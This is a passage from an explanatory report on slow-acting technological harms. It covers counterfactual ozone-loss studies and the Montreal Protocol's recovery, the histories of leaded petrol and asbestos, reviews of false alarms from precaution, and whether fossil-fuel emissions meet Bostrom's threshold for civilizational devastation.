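How much harm the treaty prevented depends on what people would have done without it. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated one possibility in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009). They assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 per cent a year from 1974 onward. Their model linked the chemistry of the atmosphere to its winds and temperatures.

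In the simulation, the world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar ozone holes lasted all year. By 2060, the summer UV radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitudes.

In the tropics, by contrast, ozone in the lower stratosphere stayed roughly constant until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing by 2058. The air there had become cold enough for the reactions on cloud particles that now occur near the poles. This is the same pattern as the snow-laden roof. A scientist who watched only that layer would have seen about eighty years of reassuring data before the collapse.

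Growth of 3 per cent a year for 91 years multiplies production by almost 15. People would probably not have kept expanding production while their skin burned in half the usual time, so the figure for 2065 is best read as the result if nobody responded to the damage. A late response would still have been harmful, because CFC-12 lasts about a century in the air, so its stock shrinks about as slowly as that of the persistent substance in the stock model.

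A second study, *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Paul Young, Anna Harper and colleagues, 2021), combined models of ozone, climate, UV damage to plants and the carbon cycle. It estimated that without controls on CFCs, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon at the end of this century. Much of that carbon would be in the air instead, adding 115 to 235 parts per million of CO2 and 0.5 to 1 degree of warming. The direct greenhouse effect of the CFCs would have added about 1.7 degrees, for a total of roughly 2.5.

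The 1.7-degree estimate follows from well-understood physics, given the assumed emissions. The plant estimate is much less certain because it extrapolates to UV levels that no forest or farm has experienced. This is partly why its range is so wide.

Neither study estimated deaths or economic losses, so they cannot show whether a world without controls would have reached Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. The result does resemble his imagined case of a synthetic gas with delayed effects on the climate. Of the three technologies, CFCs come closest to a slow-acting vulnerability.

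### How the ozone layer is recovering

By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The substances already in the air have to decay on their own. Since their peak around 2000, their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third relative to the levels before the ozone hole, as WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports. WMO, the World Meteorological Organization, gives these dates for a return to the ozone levels of 1980 if present policies continue:

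- about 2066 over the Antarctic
- 2045 over the Arctic
- 2040 in the rest of the world

The dates come from the 2022 edition of a scientific assessment that appears every four years. The core report of the next edition is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In early November 2026, NOAA and NASA scientists still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), a news report on their findings, puts the recovery of the ozone hole in the 2070s.

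Single years are a poor guide to this recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). A year later, the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles, more than twice the area of the United States. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex. Newman, who published the 2009 simulation, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. An observer with only these two years of data would conclude that the treaty had failed, even though the stock of chlorine was falling.

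An exemption in the treaty may slow the recovery. Manufacturers are still allowed to use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks (raw materials for other chemicals), because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that the practice would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that feedstock use instead rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes, as reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Together these figures imply emissions about nineteen times what negotiators would have expected from the volume used in 2000.

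At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), until about 2073. This implies recovery in 2066 without the leaks, well after WMO's estimate of 2040 for the world outside the poles. The two estimates probably measure recovery differently, one by the chlorine and bromine left in the air and the other by ozone itself, so the 33-year gap between 2040 and 2073 doesn't show how long the leaks delay recovery.

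Monitoring the air has also exposed cheating. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although no country admitted to making it. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery. The air now also contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the treaty covers, than countries' reports can explain. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments asked for more analysis of this discrepancy but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

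### Leaded petrol

Midgley was also responsible for leaded petrol. In 1921 he found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", or igniting their fuel at the wrong moment. Leaded petrol first went on sale at a garage in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923.

The danger of leaded petrol was apparent almost at once, at least to those who made the additive. In October 1924 five workers died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey after the fumes had made them delirious. Several cities banned the fuel, and the US Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. By then Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be in nearly universal use, and many cars would be unable to run on anything else, before the public and the government noticed. In this report's terms, he foresaw both late detection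 and lock-in.

A committee appointed by the Surgeon General compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not. In 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use might create different conditions and that longer experience might reveal less obvious chronic disease. It therefore asked for further studies. Industry paid for most of the research over the next forty years, and its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, maintained that the body coped well with ordinary amounts of lead.

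Several studies then added to the evidence against lead. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people would naturally have. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared children with high and low levels of lead in their milk teeth. None of the children had obvious symptoms, but those with more lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests after the researchers allowed for family background. A national survey then found that the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in lead refiners added to petrol.

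That decline had begun largely because of catalytic converters, which most new American cars had from 1975 to reduce smog. Lead ruins the converters, so petrol stations had to stock unleaded fuel. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel in many places.

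Lead leaves the blood within months of the last exposure, but it stays in bone for decades, and damage to a child's brain appears to be permanent. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that childhood exposure, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or 824 million points in total. A loss that small would be undetectable in any one person, which helps explain why it took fifty years to find.

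Worldwide estimates are higher but cover lead from every source, including paint, batteries and cookware. In *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (2023), Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated that in 2019 lead exposure caused the loss of 765 million IQ points among children under five and 5.5 million adult deaths from heart disease and strokes. The Global Burden of Disease study had estimated about 900,000 deaths for the same year, but it counted only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure, while Larsen and Sánchez-Triana included other effects on the heart and arteries. The World Health Organization has since used a figure of more than 1.5 million for 2021. With estimates this far apart, nobody knows how many more people will die from exposure to leaded petrol, but some certainly will, because people who grew up beside busy roads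 in the 1970s are now reaching the age when heart disease is common.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, heat-resistant fibres. Large-scale mining began in Canada in the late 1870s, and manufacturers put the fibres into insulation, cement, textiles and brake linings. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was harming workers and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope.

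British doctors described asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in the 1920s. A government study in 1930 found it in about a quarter of the asbestos workers examined, and Britain introduced rules on dust in factories the next year. The rules did not cover builders, shipyard workers or anyone else who handled the finished products, and asbestos use grew for decades afterward.

Cancer took longer to recognize because it appears so long after exposure. Inhaled fibres can stay in the lungs or their lining for life, causing chronic inflammation and damaging cells. This can lead to lung cancer or to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining. Mesothelioma usually appears 30 to 50 years after the first exposure. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll studied 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in dusty parts of one British factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, and he would have expected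 fewer than one. Five years later, Chris Wagner and colleagues described 33 cases of mesothelioma in South Africa, nearly all in people who had worked with asbestos or lived near the mines.

In 1985 Britain banned the two types of asbestos considered most dangerous, and in 1999 it banned the remaining one, white asbestos. Its mesothelioma deaths are an example of committed harm. The disease killed 153 people in 1968, when British asbestos consumption was near its height, and about 2,500 a year in the 2010s, more than a decade after the complete ban. Judging the risk in 1968 by that year's deaths would have underestimated it by a factor of about sixteen.

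The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work. About 70 countries have banned asbestos, including the whole EU since 2005. In the United States, a court overturned most of an earlier ban in 1991, and the Environmental Protection Agency banned the remaining uses of white asbestos only in 2024, with phase-out periods of up to twelve years. Russia, Kazakhstan and China still mine it on a large scale, mostly for cheap cement roofing and pipes in Asia. Millions of older buildings contain asbestos, even in places where installing it is now illegal, so demolition and repair work will expose people for decades.

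### Why were CFCs controlled faster?

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wide use | 1930s | 1920s | 1880s |
| First credible warning | 1974 | 1924–25 | 1898 |
| Decisive evidence | 1985–88 | 1979–83 | 1955–60 |
| Effective control | 1996 in industrial countries, 2010 elsewhere | 1996 in the United States, 2021 worldwide | 1999 in Britain, still none worldwide |
| Harm still to come | Thinner ozone until about 2040, or 2066 over the Antarctic | Heart disease and lasting IQ loss in people already exposed | Cancers for decades, and new exposure from old buildings |

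CFCs were phased out before leaded petrol and asbestos, the reverse of the order Bostrom's typology would suggest. CFCs from any country thin the ozone layer over all countries, so each government had a reason to let others bear the cost of stopping. Lead and asbestos mostly harm people near where they are used, so any government could have protected its own citizens without a treaty.

Part of the difference comes from the starting date. There was no environmental agency to receive a warning in 1898 or 1925, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency was four years old in 1974. The gap narrows if we count from the decisive evidence, using the first year in each row of the table. Industrial countries then took 11 years to end CFC production, and the United States took 17 to end the use of leaded petrol on the road. Asbestos still took much longer, at 44 years in Britain.

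All three technologies had substitutes, although substitutes are the usual explanation for the success with CFCs. Engineers in the 1920s knew that alcohol prevents knocking, and refiners could make better petrol at somewhat higher cost. Glass fibre and other materials could do many of the jobs of asbestos. Substitutes also do not always have to be ready in advance. Most replacements for CFCs in refrigerators were not ready in 1987, and the prospect of limits encouraged companies to develop them.

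The number of producers does not explain much by itself either. About twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Even fewer companies made tetraethyl lead. One of the last, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq who could keep the additive in use. A small group of companies is easier to regulate, but it can also organize resistance more easily. How the companies expected to earn money afterwards probably mattered more. DuPont could sell replacement refrigerants to the same customers, and it announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The lead companies had no comparable product.

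The ozone hole made the danger of CFCs visible, and satellite maps of it appeared on television around the world. But asbestos had produced visible victims since the 1920s without a comparable response. Most were industrial workers with little political influence, and the victims fell ill one at a time. Ozone loss threatened everybody with skin cancer, including voters and ministers in rich countries.

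Those countries also had a strong interest in acting. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites a US government analysis from the 1980s that put the treaty's benefits to the United States at about 170 times its costs, mainly because of the skin cancers avoided. Even if the United States had acted alone, the estimated benefits were about 65 times the costs, so it had little reason to wait for others. The estimates depend on the value officials gave to lives saved many decades later, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

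Developing countries had less to gain, and trade measures and money brought them in. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a country outside it risked losing its suppliers and export markets. A fund pays for developing countries to switch to other substances, and governments agreed on a budget of 695 million dollars for 2027 to 2029, including 360 million in new money. The effects of the trade measures and the fund are difficult to separate because the fund began soon after the treaty and nearly every country joined within a few years. Neither asbestos nor leaded petrol had an equivalent. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, could require exporters of white asbestos to obtain the importing country's informed consent, but listing a substance needs consensus, and a few countries have repeatedly blocked the listing of white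 asbestos.

The European Environment Agency points out that prevention usually has tangible, short-term costs that fall on identifiable people, while the costs of inaction are vaguer and come later. This is true of all three cases. With CFCs, the costs of prevention turned out to be small, and the largest producer expected to survive them. These conditions seem to explain the response to CFCs better than the visibility of the ozone hole does, although three cases are too few to measure how much each factor mattered.

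### Does precaution produce false alarms?

These histories seem to favour acting on early warnings. Critics reply that governments would then restrict many harmless technologies. In the words of a commentary from Cambridge Network, they regard the precautionary principle, which permits action before proof of harm, as a blunt instrument for bludgeoning new technologies to death. The agency's first volume contained no answer to this objection, because in all its cases people had acted too late. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

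In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples by searching the literature and interviewing people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as overreactions, most of them from four publications by critics of regulation. For each case they consulted reviews by international bodies where these existed, then national reviews, then individual studies.

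A case counted as a real false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have taken measures against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. Four of the 88 passed:

- the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a process that does not occur in people
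- restrictions on food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs
- measures against a return of southern leaf blight, a disease of maize

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Critics had called acid rain harmless to American forests, for example, but it had damaged sensitive spruce and fir forests at high altitude. In another third, the evidence was too uncertain to show whether the risk was real. The rest were alarms that led to no regulation, cases where critics had overlooked another hazard of the same activity, and measures that reduced one risk while increasing another.

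Only four of the report's 88 cases were clear false alarms. The cases are a list of complaints, so this figure measures how often a particular set of critics was demonstrably right. Nobody knows how many precautionary measures governments took without anyone complaining in print, so the share of measures that were mistaken cannot be calculated from it. The figure therefore does not support PreventionWeb's summary of the report as showing that precaution is "nearly always beneficial".

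The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. If regulators restrict a substance and the evidence stays unclear for thirty years, the case does not count as a false alarm, although people bear the burden of the restriction throughout. If all of the uncertain third, about 29 cases, proved harmless and regulators had acted on each of them, false alarms would rise from 4 to 33, or 38 per cent of the list. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the result depends on unfinished research. Hansen and Tickner note how rarely anyone proves safety, citing the World Health Organization's cancer agency, which had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

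The evidence on mobile phones, one of their uncertain cases, has since become clearer. A 2024 review by Ken Karipidis and colleagues, commissioned by the World Health Organization, found with moderate certainty that mobile phones probably do not increase the risk of brain cancer. The case might still not meet the definition, because most governments gave advice about phones and did not restrict them.

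Hansen and Tickner class the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as an unregulated alarm, so under the requirement of regulation it does not count against precaution. Yet frightened parents refused the vaccine and children caught measles. Leaving the claim out is reasonable for a study of regulation, but anyone who wants to know how much false warnings harm society would have to include it.

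Even so, the review is evidence against the critics' case. They had a strong incentive to publish their best examples, yet about a third of these were real dangers. The four confirmed errors are also of little use for judging slow harms, because the swine flu and maize measures responded to outbreaks that would have developed within months. Their harm was mainly economic, although the flu campaign also caused some deaths.

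### The problem of choosing cases by their outcome

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored. But they compare their review of false alarms with case histories that editors chose because people had ignored a warning. The European Environment Agency describes the first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* as covering "a selection" of hazards. Its fourteen cases show that late action happens and can do great harm, but not how common it is.

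Examples like these leave out two kinds of case. If regulators act on a warning in time, there is no disaster for historians to study. If they ignore a warning and nothing happens, hardly anyone remembers the warning. Suppose that in 1898 factory inspectors had reported a hundred different dusts as dangerous and ninety-five had proved harmless. The history of asbestos would read the same as it does now, with Deane's report and the regret that nobody listened, but ignoring her would look much more understandable.

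Hindsight also affects the dates. A historian who knows the outcome can search backward for the earliest person who was right and call that warning credible. But Lovelock and colleagues were respected scientists too, and in 1973 their view that CFCs were harmless would have seemed at least as credible as a worry about ozone. The agency concedes that some people would date the first clues about CFCs earlier than 1974. An earlier date lengthens the measured delay, even though the response is the same.

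This selection matters for claims about frequency, such as how often early warnings prove right or how long governments usually take to respond. It does not change the facts of individual cases, such as the several decades between asbestos exposure and mesothelioma deaths in Britain, or CFC-12's lifetime of about a century.

A fairer test would fix the sample before anyone looked at the results. Researchers could collect every warning about a chemical or product in the leading scientific journals of 1974, agree on what made a warning credible at the time, and record what had happened to each one fifty years later. The sample would include Molina and Rowland's paper along with warnings that are now forgotten. Such a study would give the first real estimate of how often precaution would have been worthwhile. It would still miss any harm that nobody warned about in 1974, including any that remains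 undiscovered today.

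## Are fossil fuels a slow-acting vulnerability?

Most of the decisions about CFCs, leaded petrol and asbestos are in the past, so historians can compare the warnings with the results. People are still making decisions about fossil fuels, and some of the harm is centuries away. People also depend on fossil fuels far more than they did on spray cans or asbestos roofing. The historian Michael Bess notes in *Fossil Fuels and Climate Change*, a chapter of his 2022 book *Planet in Peril*, that coal, oil and gas supply about 85 per cent of the energy people use.

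### Why warming follows total emissions

The warming that CO2 causes depends on how much of it people have emitted in total, and hardly at all on when they emitted it:

warming from CO2 = k × total CO2 emitted

The IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate research, puts k at 0.45 degrees Celsius per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, for which the formula gives 1.08 degrees of warming. The panel's best estimate of actual warming by the 2010s is 1.07 degrees. The match is partly luck, because the formula omits other greenhouse gases, which warm the planet, and particles from smoke and exhaust, which cool it. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (Palazzo Corner, Siegert and colleagues, 2023) puts these two effects at about the same size, so they have roughly cancelled.

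It is surprising that warming rises in a straight line with total CO2 emissions, because each extra tonne of CO2 in the air traps less additional heat than the one before. Raising the concentration from 300 to 450 parts per million has about the same direct effect as raising it from 450 to 675. But as emissions add up, the land and ocean absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air. The ocean also becomes less effective at drawing heat away from the surface. Together these changes roughly make up for the weaker effect of each tonne. This balance is not guaranteed, and there is little evidence that the relationship would hold if people removed more CO2 than they emitted.

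Suppose people kept emitting CO2 at the 2026 rate of 43.3 billion tonnes a year for another 25 years. They would add about 1,083 billion tonnes, and the extra warming would be:

1,083 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000 = 0.49 degrees

The ends of the IPCC's range give 0.29 and 0.68 degrees. According to CSIRO, people can emit another 1,035 billion tonnes before warming reaches 2 degrees, which would take about 24 years, but only 150 billion tonnes before it reaches 1.5 degrees. The difference between these two budgets implies about 0.56 degrees of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes. This is higher than the central value of k, mainly because such budgets also account for warming from other gases.

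The bath comparison makes the problem look easier than it is. Halving emissions would stop the CO2 concentration from rising for a time, but the temperature would keep rising because the ocean would still be warming in response to the CO2 already in the air. To stop the warming, people have to reach net zero, which means removing as much CO2 as they emit.

### After emissions reach zero

Once emissions reached net zero, the temperature would probably stay about level for decades. The land and ocean would keep absorbing CO2, which has a cooling effect, but the ocean would also take up less heat as it warmed, leaving more at the surface.

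MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020), in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, compared 18 climate models in which emissions stopped abruptly after a total of about 3,700 billion tonnes of CO2. Fifty years later, the temperature had changed by between −0.36 and +0.29 degrees, with an average of −0.07. In one earlier, longer simulation, however, the planet cooled for some decades and then warmed again, ending up 0.5 degrees hotter a thousand years after emissions stopped. Palazzo Corner and colleagues warn that current models do not fully represent the slow processes involved, and see a real chance that warming after net zero could add more than 15 per cent to the total.

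Bess admits that he used to expect the climate to return quickly to its old state once people cut emissions. In the models, however, the temperature levels off but stays high after emissions stop, so heatwaves like those of that year would keep recurring. The models also give little support to Bess's worst case, in which emissions reach zero by the 2080s but thawing permafrost, melting ice and wildfires keep the climate warming rapidly. Such feedbacks are real, and models may underestimate them, but prolonged rapid warming after net zero lies well outside the fifty-year results.

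The sea would keep rising whatever the temperature did, because ice sheets and the deep ocean take centuries to adjust. In *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues estimated how far the sea would rise by 2300 if all greenhouse gas emissions stopped in a given year. The table shows their middle estimates in metres above the average for 1995 to 2014.

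| Year emissions stop | Emissions follow current policies until then | Emissions fall steeply until then |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2050 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 2090 | 1.08 | 0.44 |

Thirty more years of emissions under current policies would therefore double the rise that was already unavoidable in 2020. The range for 2050 is wide, from 0.41 to 0.88 metres, largely because ice sheets are hard to predict. ICCI's *Today's Emissions Choices Cause Stark Differences in Future Sea-Level Rise from Antarctica* (2025) summarizes a study which found that very high emissions would make Antarctic ice loss self-sustaining and raise the sea by up to 6 metres by 2300. The IPCC expects a rise over 2,000 years of 2 to 3 metres if warming stops at 1.5 degrees and 19 to 22 metres if it reaches 5, though it has low confidence in these figures.

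People could in principle reverse the warming by taking CO2 out of the air. So far, new removal methods such as burying charcoal offset in a year what fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes, according to the geographer Julia Pongratz in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). Even if people removed CO2 on a huge scale, sea levels would take centuries or millennia to start falling.

### What people knew, and when

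The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C. Today's best estimate is about 3°C. Arrhenius was mainly trying to explain the ice ages, and he thought industry would take many centuries to change the climate much. He also expected people in cold countries to welcome the change.

In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, compiled readings from about 200 weather stations. He found that the world had warmed by about a quarter of a degree in fifty years, and he attributed more than half of the current rate of warming to CO2 from fuel. Most meteorologists doubted him, partly because many scientists expected the ocean to absorb nearly all the extra CO2. Callendar thought the warming would do good by keeping the glaciers away.

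Charles David Keeling, an American chemist, settled the question of whether CO2 was accumulating. In 1958 he began measuring atmospheric CO2 continuously on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii far from any factory. The concentration was then about 315 parts per million, and within a few years his record showed it climbing steadily. The concentration has risen by more than a third since 1958.

In 1965 a panel of scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson that CO2 from fossil fuels could change the climate noticeably by 2000. In a 1979 report for the US National Academy of Sciences, a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling CO2 would cause 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius of warming.

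Oil companies were studying the subject as well. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected every projection of global warming they could find in documents and papers by ExxonMobil's scientists from 1977 to 2003, and compared each with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83 per cent were accurate. On average the company's scientists projected 0.20 degrees of warming per decade, close to what happened. They also expected human-caused warming to first become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC reported a discernible human influence in 1995.

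Some of the projections came from outside researchers' models, and Exxon's scientists published part of their work in journals, so governments could have learned elsewhere what the company knew. Exxon denies that it misled the public, but the comparison shows that its executives contradicted their own experts when they called climate science too uncertain to act on.

In Bostrom's terms, fossil fuels probably began as a Type 0 danger, since even a perfectly coordinated world in 1900 would have kept burning coal. By 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, the danger was closer to Type 2b, a failure of coordination. According to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, 58 per cent of the emissions between 1850 and 2019 occurred before 1990. If emissions since 2019 are included, nearly half of all human CO2 emissions date from 1990 or later. By the formula, these later emissions account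 for almost 0.6 degrees of warming.

### Why use continued

Fossil fuels bring immediate benefits to the people who burn them. A farmer who buys a diesel pump gets a larger harvest the same year. The average person today uses about four times as much energy as people did in the early nineteenth century. Bess attributes longer lives, lower infant mortality and less extreme poverty to an economic revolution powered largely by fossil fuels.

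One person's use of fossil fuels harms the climate too little for that person to notice. Someone whose driving emits 2 tonnes of CO2 a year adds 100 tonnes over fifty years, which warms the planet by less than a ten-billionth of a degree. That warming affects everybody on Earth, including people born long after the driver's death. The driver suffers almost none of the harm and cannot bargain with most of the people it affects. A small country deciding whether to cut its emissions is in much the same position.

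Past investment also holds the system in place. Gregory Unruh argued in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000) that technologies and institutions reinforce each other and form a "techno-institutional complex". As people buy more cars, manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply, and filling stations spread. Governments build roads and come to rely on fuel taxes. Universities train engineers for the industry, and unions and motoring clubs defend it. A better technology may then fail to displace the car, even if it would have won from an equal start.

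Dan Tong and colleagues (2019) estimated part of this lock-in. They found that the power plants, factories and vehicles then in existence would emit about 658 billion tonnes of CO2 if their owners ran them for a normal lifetime, enough to warm the planet by about 0.3°C. The estimate ranges from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long the equipment lasts and how heavily people use it. Owners could scrap the equipment early, but they would lose money.

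Lock-in may also explain why emissions have recovered after past shocks. Fossil emissions fell by 1.5 per cent in the financial crisis of 2009 and by 5.7 per cent in the pandemic year of 2020, but later reached new highs both times. The small fall projected for 2026 is partly due to the Iran conflict. Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the research behind that projection, says in News' *Iran war disruption expected to curb global fossil fuel emissions, scientists say* (2026) that such a reduction "is not a sustainable climate solution".

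Companies that sold fossil fuels worked to delay limits on them. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, lobbied against binding cuts from 1989 to 2002. In 1998 a task force that met at the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that would count as a success if ordinary citizens came to recognize uncertainties in climate science. A year earlier, Exxon's chairman, Lee Raymond, had said in Beijing that waiting twenty years to act would hardly affect temperatures in the middle of the next century. People emitted roughly 700 billion tonnes of CO2 in those twenty years, or about 0.3 degrees of warming by the formula. No policy would have prevented all of those emissions, but preventing even half would have made a lasting difference.

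It is hard to say how much this campaign delayed action. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023), the researcher Luke Kemp blames the delay so far primarily on the fossil fuel industry and the wealthy people who benefit from it. That seems too strong for the whole world. China's government did not need to win over sceptical voters, and the country's emissions grew fastest after 2000 because coal was the cheapest way to supply its industry. Organized doubt probably mattered most in the United States, which was then the largest emitter and had great influence over any treaty.

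### Misreading the stock

Many people also misjudge how emissions accumulate, even when nobody has tried to mislead them. John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney tested this in *Understanding public complacency about climate change* (2007). They gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a short description of the problem taken from an IPCC summary. Some students then saw a graph in which CO2 rose from about 370 parts per million to 400 and levelled off by 2100. Others saw it fall to 340. The students had to sketch the emissions and natural removal that would produce that result.

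Emissions at the time were about twice the rate of removal, so the lines for emissions and removal had to meet for the concentration to level off. But 84 per cent of the students drew lines that broke this rule, and nearly two thirds thought the concentration could level off while emissions stayed above removal. A typical sketch showed emissions rising slightly and then levelling off, copying the shape of the CO2 graph. The students made this mistake even though three fifths of them had degrees in science, engineering or mathematics.

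Someone who makes this mistake will think that holding emissions at today's level would stop the problem from getting worse. They will also think it is safe to wait for clearer evidence, because a quick cut in emissions could fix the problem later. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that this belief may explain weak support for climate policy better than indifference to the future does.

Their experiment assessed students' graphs, however, and did not test whether those who drew them correctly were more in favour of cutting emissions. Part of the difficulty also comes from how the task is presented. Helen Fischer, Christina Degen and Joachim Funke (2015) found that people reason better about stocks and flows when the problem is described in words instead of graphs. The mistake can therefore be partly corrected, but voters who fully understood how carbon dioxide accumulates would still have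 to agree on who should cut emissions.

### Does the harm reach Bostrom's threshold?

Fossil fuels would reach Bostrom's threshold only if they killed 15 per cent of humanity or cut world GDP by more than half for over a decade. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected up to 2.8 degrees of warming this century under current policies, down from 3.1 degrees in the previous year's report. A change of method accounted for 0.1 degrees of the drop. If countries carried out all their pledges, warming would be 2.3 to 2.5 degrees.

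Published estimates of deaths fall well short of the threshold. In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), Daniel Bressler estimated that 4.1 degrees of warming by 2100 would cause 83 million extra deaths by then. That is about 7 per cent of the 1.2 billion needed to meet the threshold, although Bressler counted only deaths from changes in temperature and left out famine, storms and war.

Air pollution from fossil fuels may kill far more people than warming. Jos Lelieveld and colleagues (2023) estimate that it causes 5.1 million deaths a year, and other estimates range from about 1 million to more than 8 million. At Lelieveld's rate, about 380 million people would die over 75 years. Adding Bressler's figure brings the total to less than 40 per cent of the threshold. Most pollution deaths would also stop fairly soon after the burning stopped, so they are a different kind of harm from warming.

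Economic estimates vary even more. In 2017 the economist William Nordhaus estimated the damage from 3 degrees of warming at about 2 per cent of world income. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz (2024) calculated that very high emissions would cut income by about 60 per cent by 2100. Other researchers then found that much of this result came from faulty data for Uzbekistan. Without those data, the loss fell to 23 per cent. *Nature*, which had published the paper, retracted it in December 2025.

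Even the retracted figure would not clearly have met Bostrom's threshold, because it measured the loss against a future without further warming. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 75 years and then lost 62 per cent of its output, it would still be about two thirds larger than it is today. This baseline problem arises with any gradual decline.

### The dispute over catastrophic warming

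These estimates mostly describe gradual damage to a society that otherwise keeps working. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and ten colleagues objected that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes, and proposed studying how warming might cause mass deaths, set off one crisis after another or combine with dangers such as war. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They called the loss of a tenth "decimation", so Bostrom's 15 per cent lies between their two population thresholds.

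*Climate Endgame* argued for research but did not estimate how probable any of this was. Kemp's 2023 chapter adds evidence that high warming is neglected. More than 60 per cent of the IPCC authors who answered a survey expected at least 3 degrees of warming by 2100, yet less than a tenth of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports are that high.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in a 2022 letter that climate research overuses an extreme scenario. Many studies of climate damage rely on RCP8.5, which assumes an increase in coal use that the three consider implausible. Both complaints can be true, because researchers can overuse one extreme emissions scenario and still do little work on how 3 or 4 degrees of warming would affect food supplies and governments.

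Kemp accepts that the highest emissions scenario has become less likely, but argues that lower emissions could still cause high temperatures if the Earth responds strongly. His estimate of an 18 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would cause at least 4.5 degrees of warming looks too high. The IPCC range he cites puts the likely warming at 2.5 to 4 degrees, which leaves at most about a one-in-six chance of exceeding even 4.

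His argument about fragile societies is stronger. The Maya city of Caracol, for example, came through one drought with few signs of breakdown but fell into a lasting crisis during another of similar severity, after war and inequality had weakened it. If the same holds for modern states, no particular temperature marks the start of catastrophe, and 2 degrees could be enough in a badly divided world. But it would also be hard to say how many of the deaths in such a crisis were due to warming.

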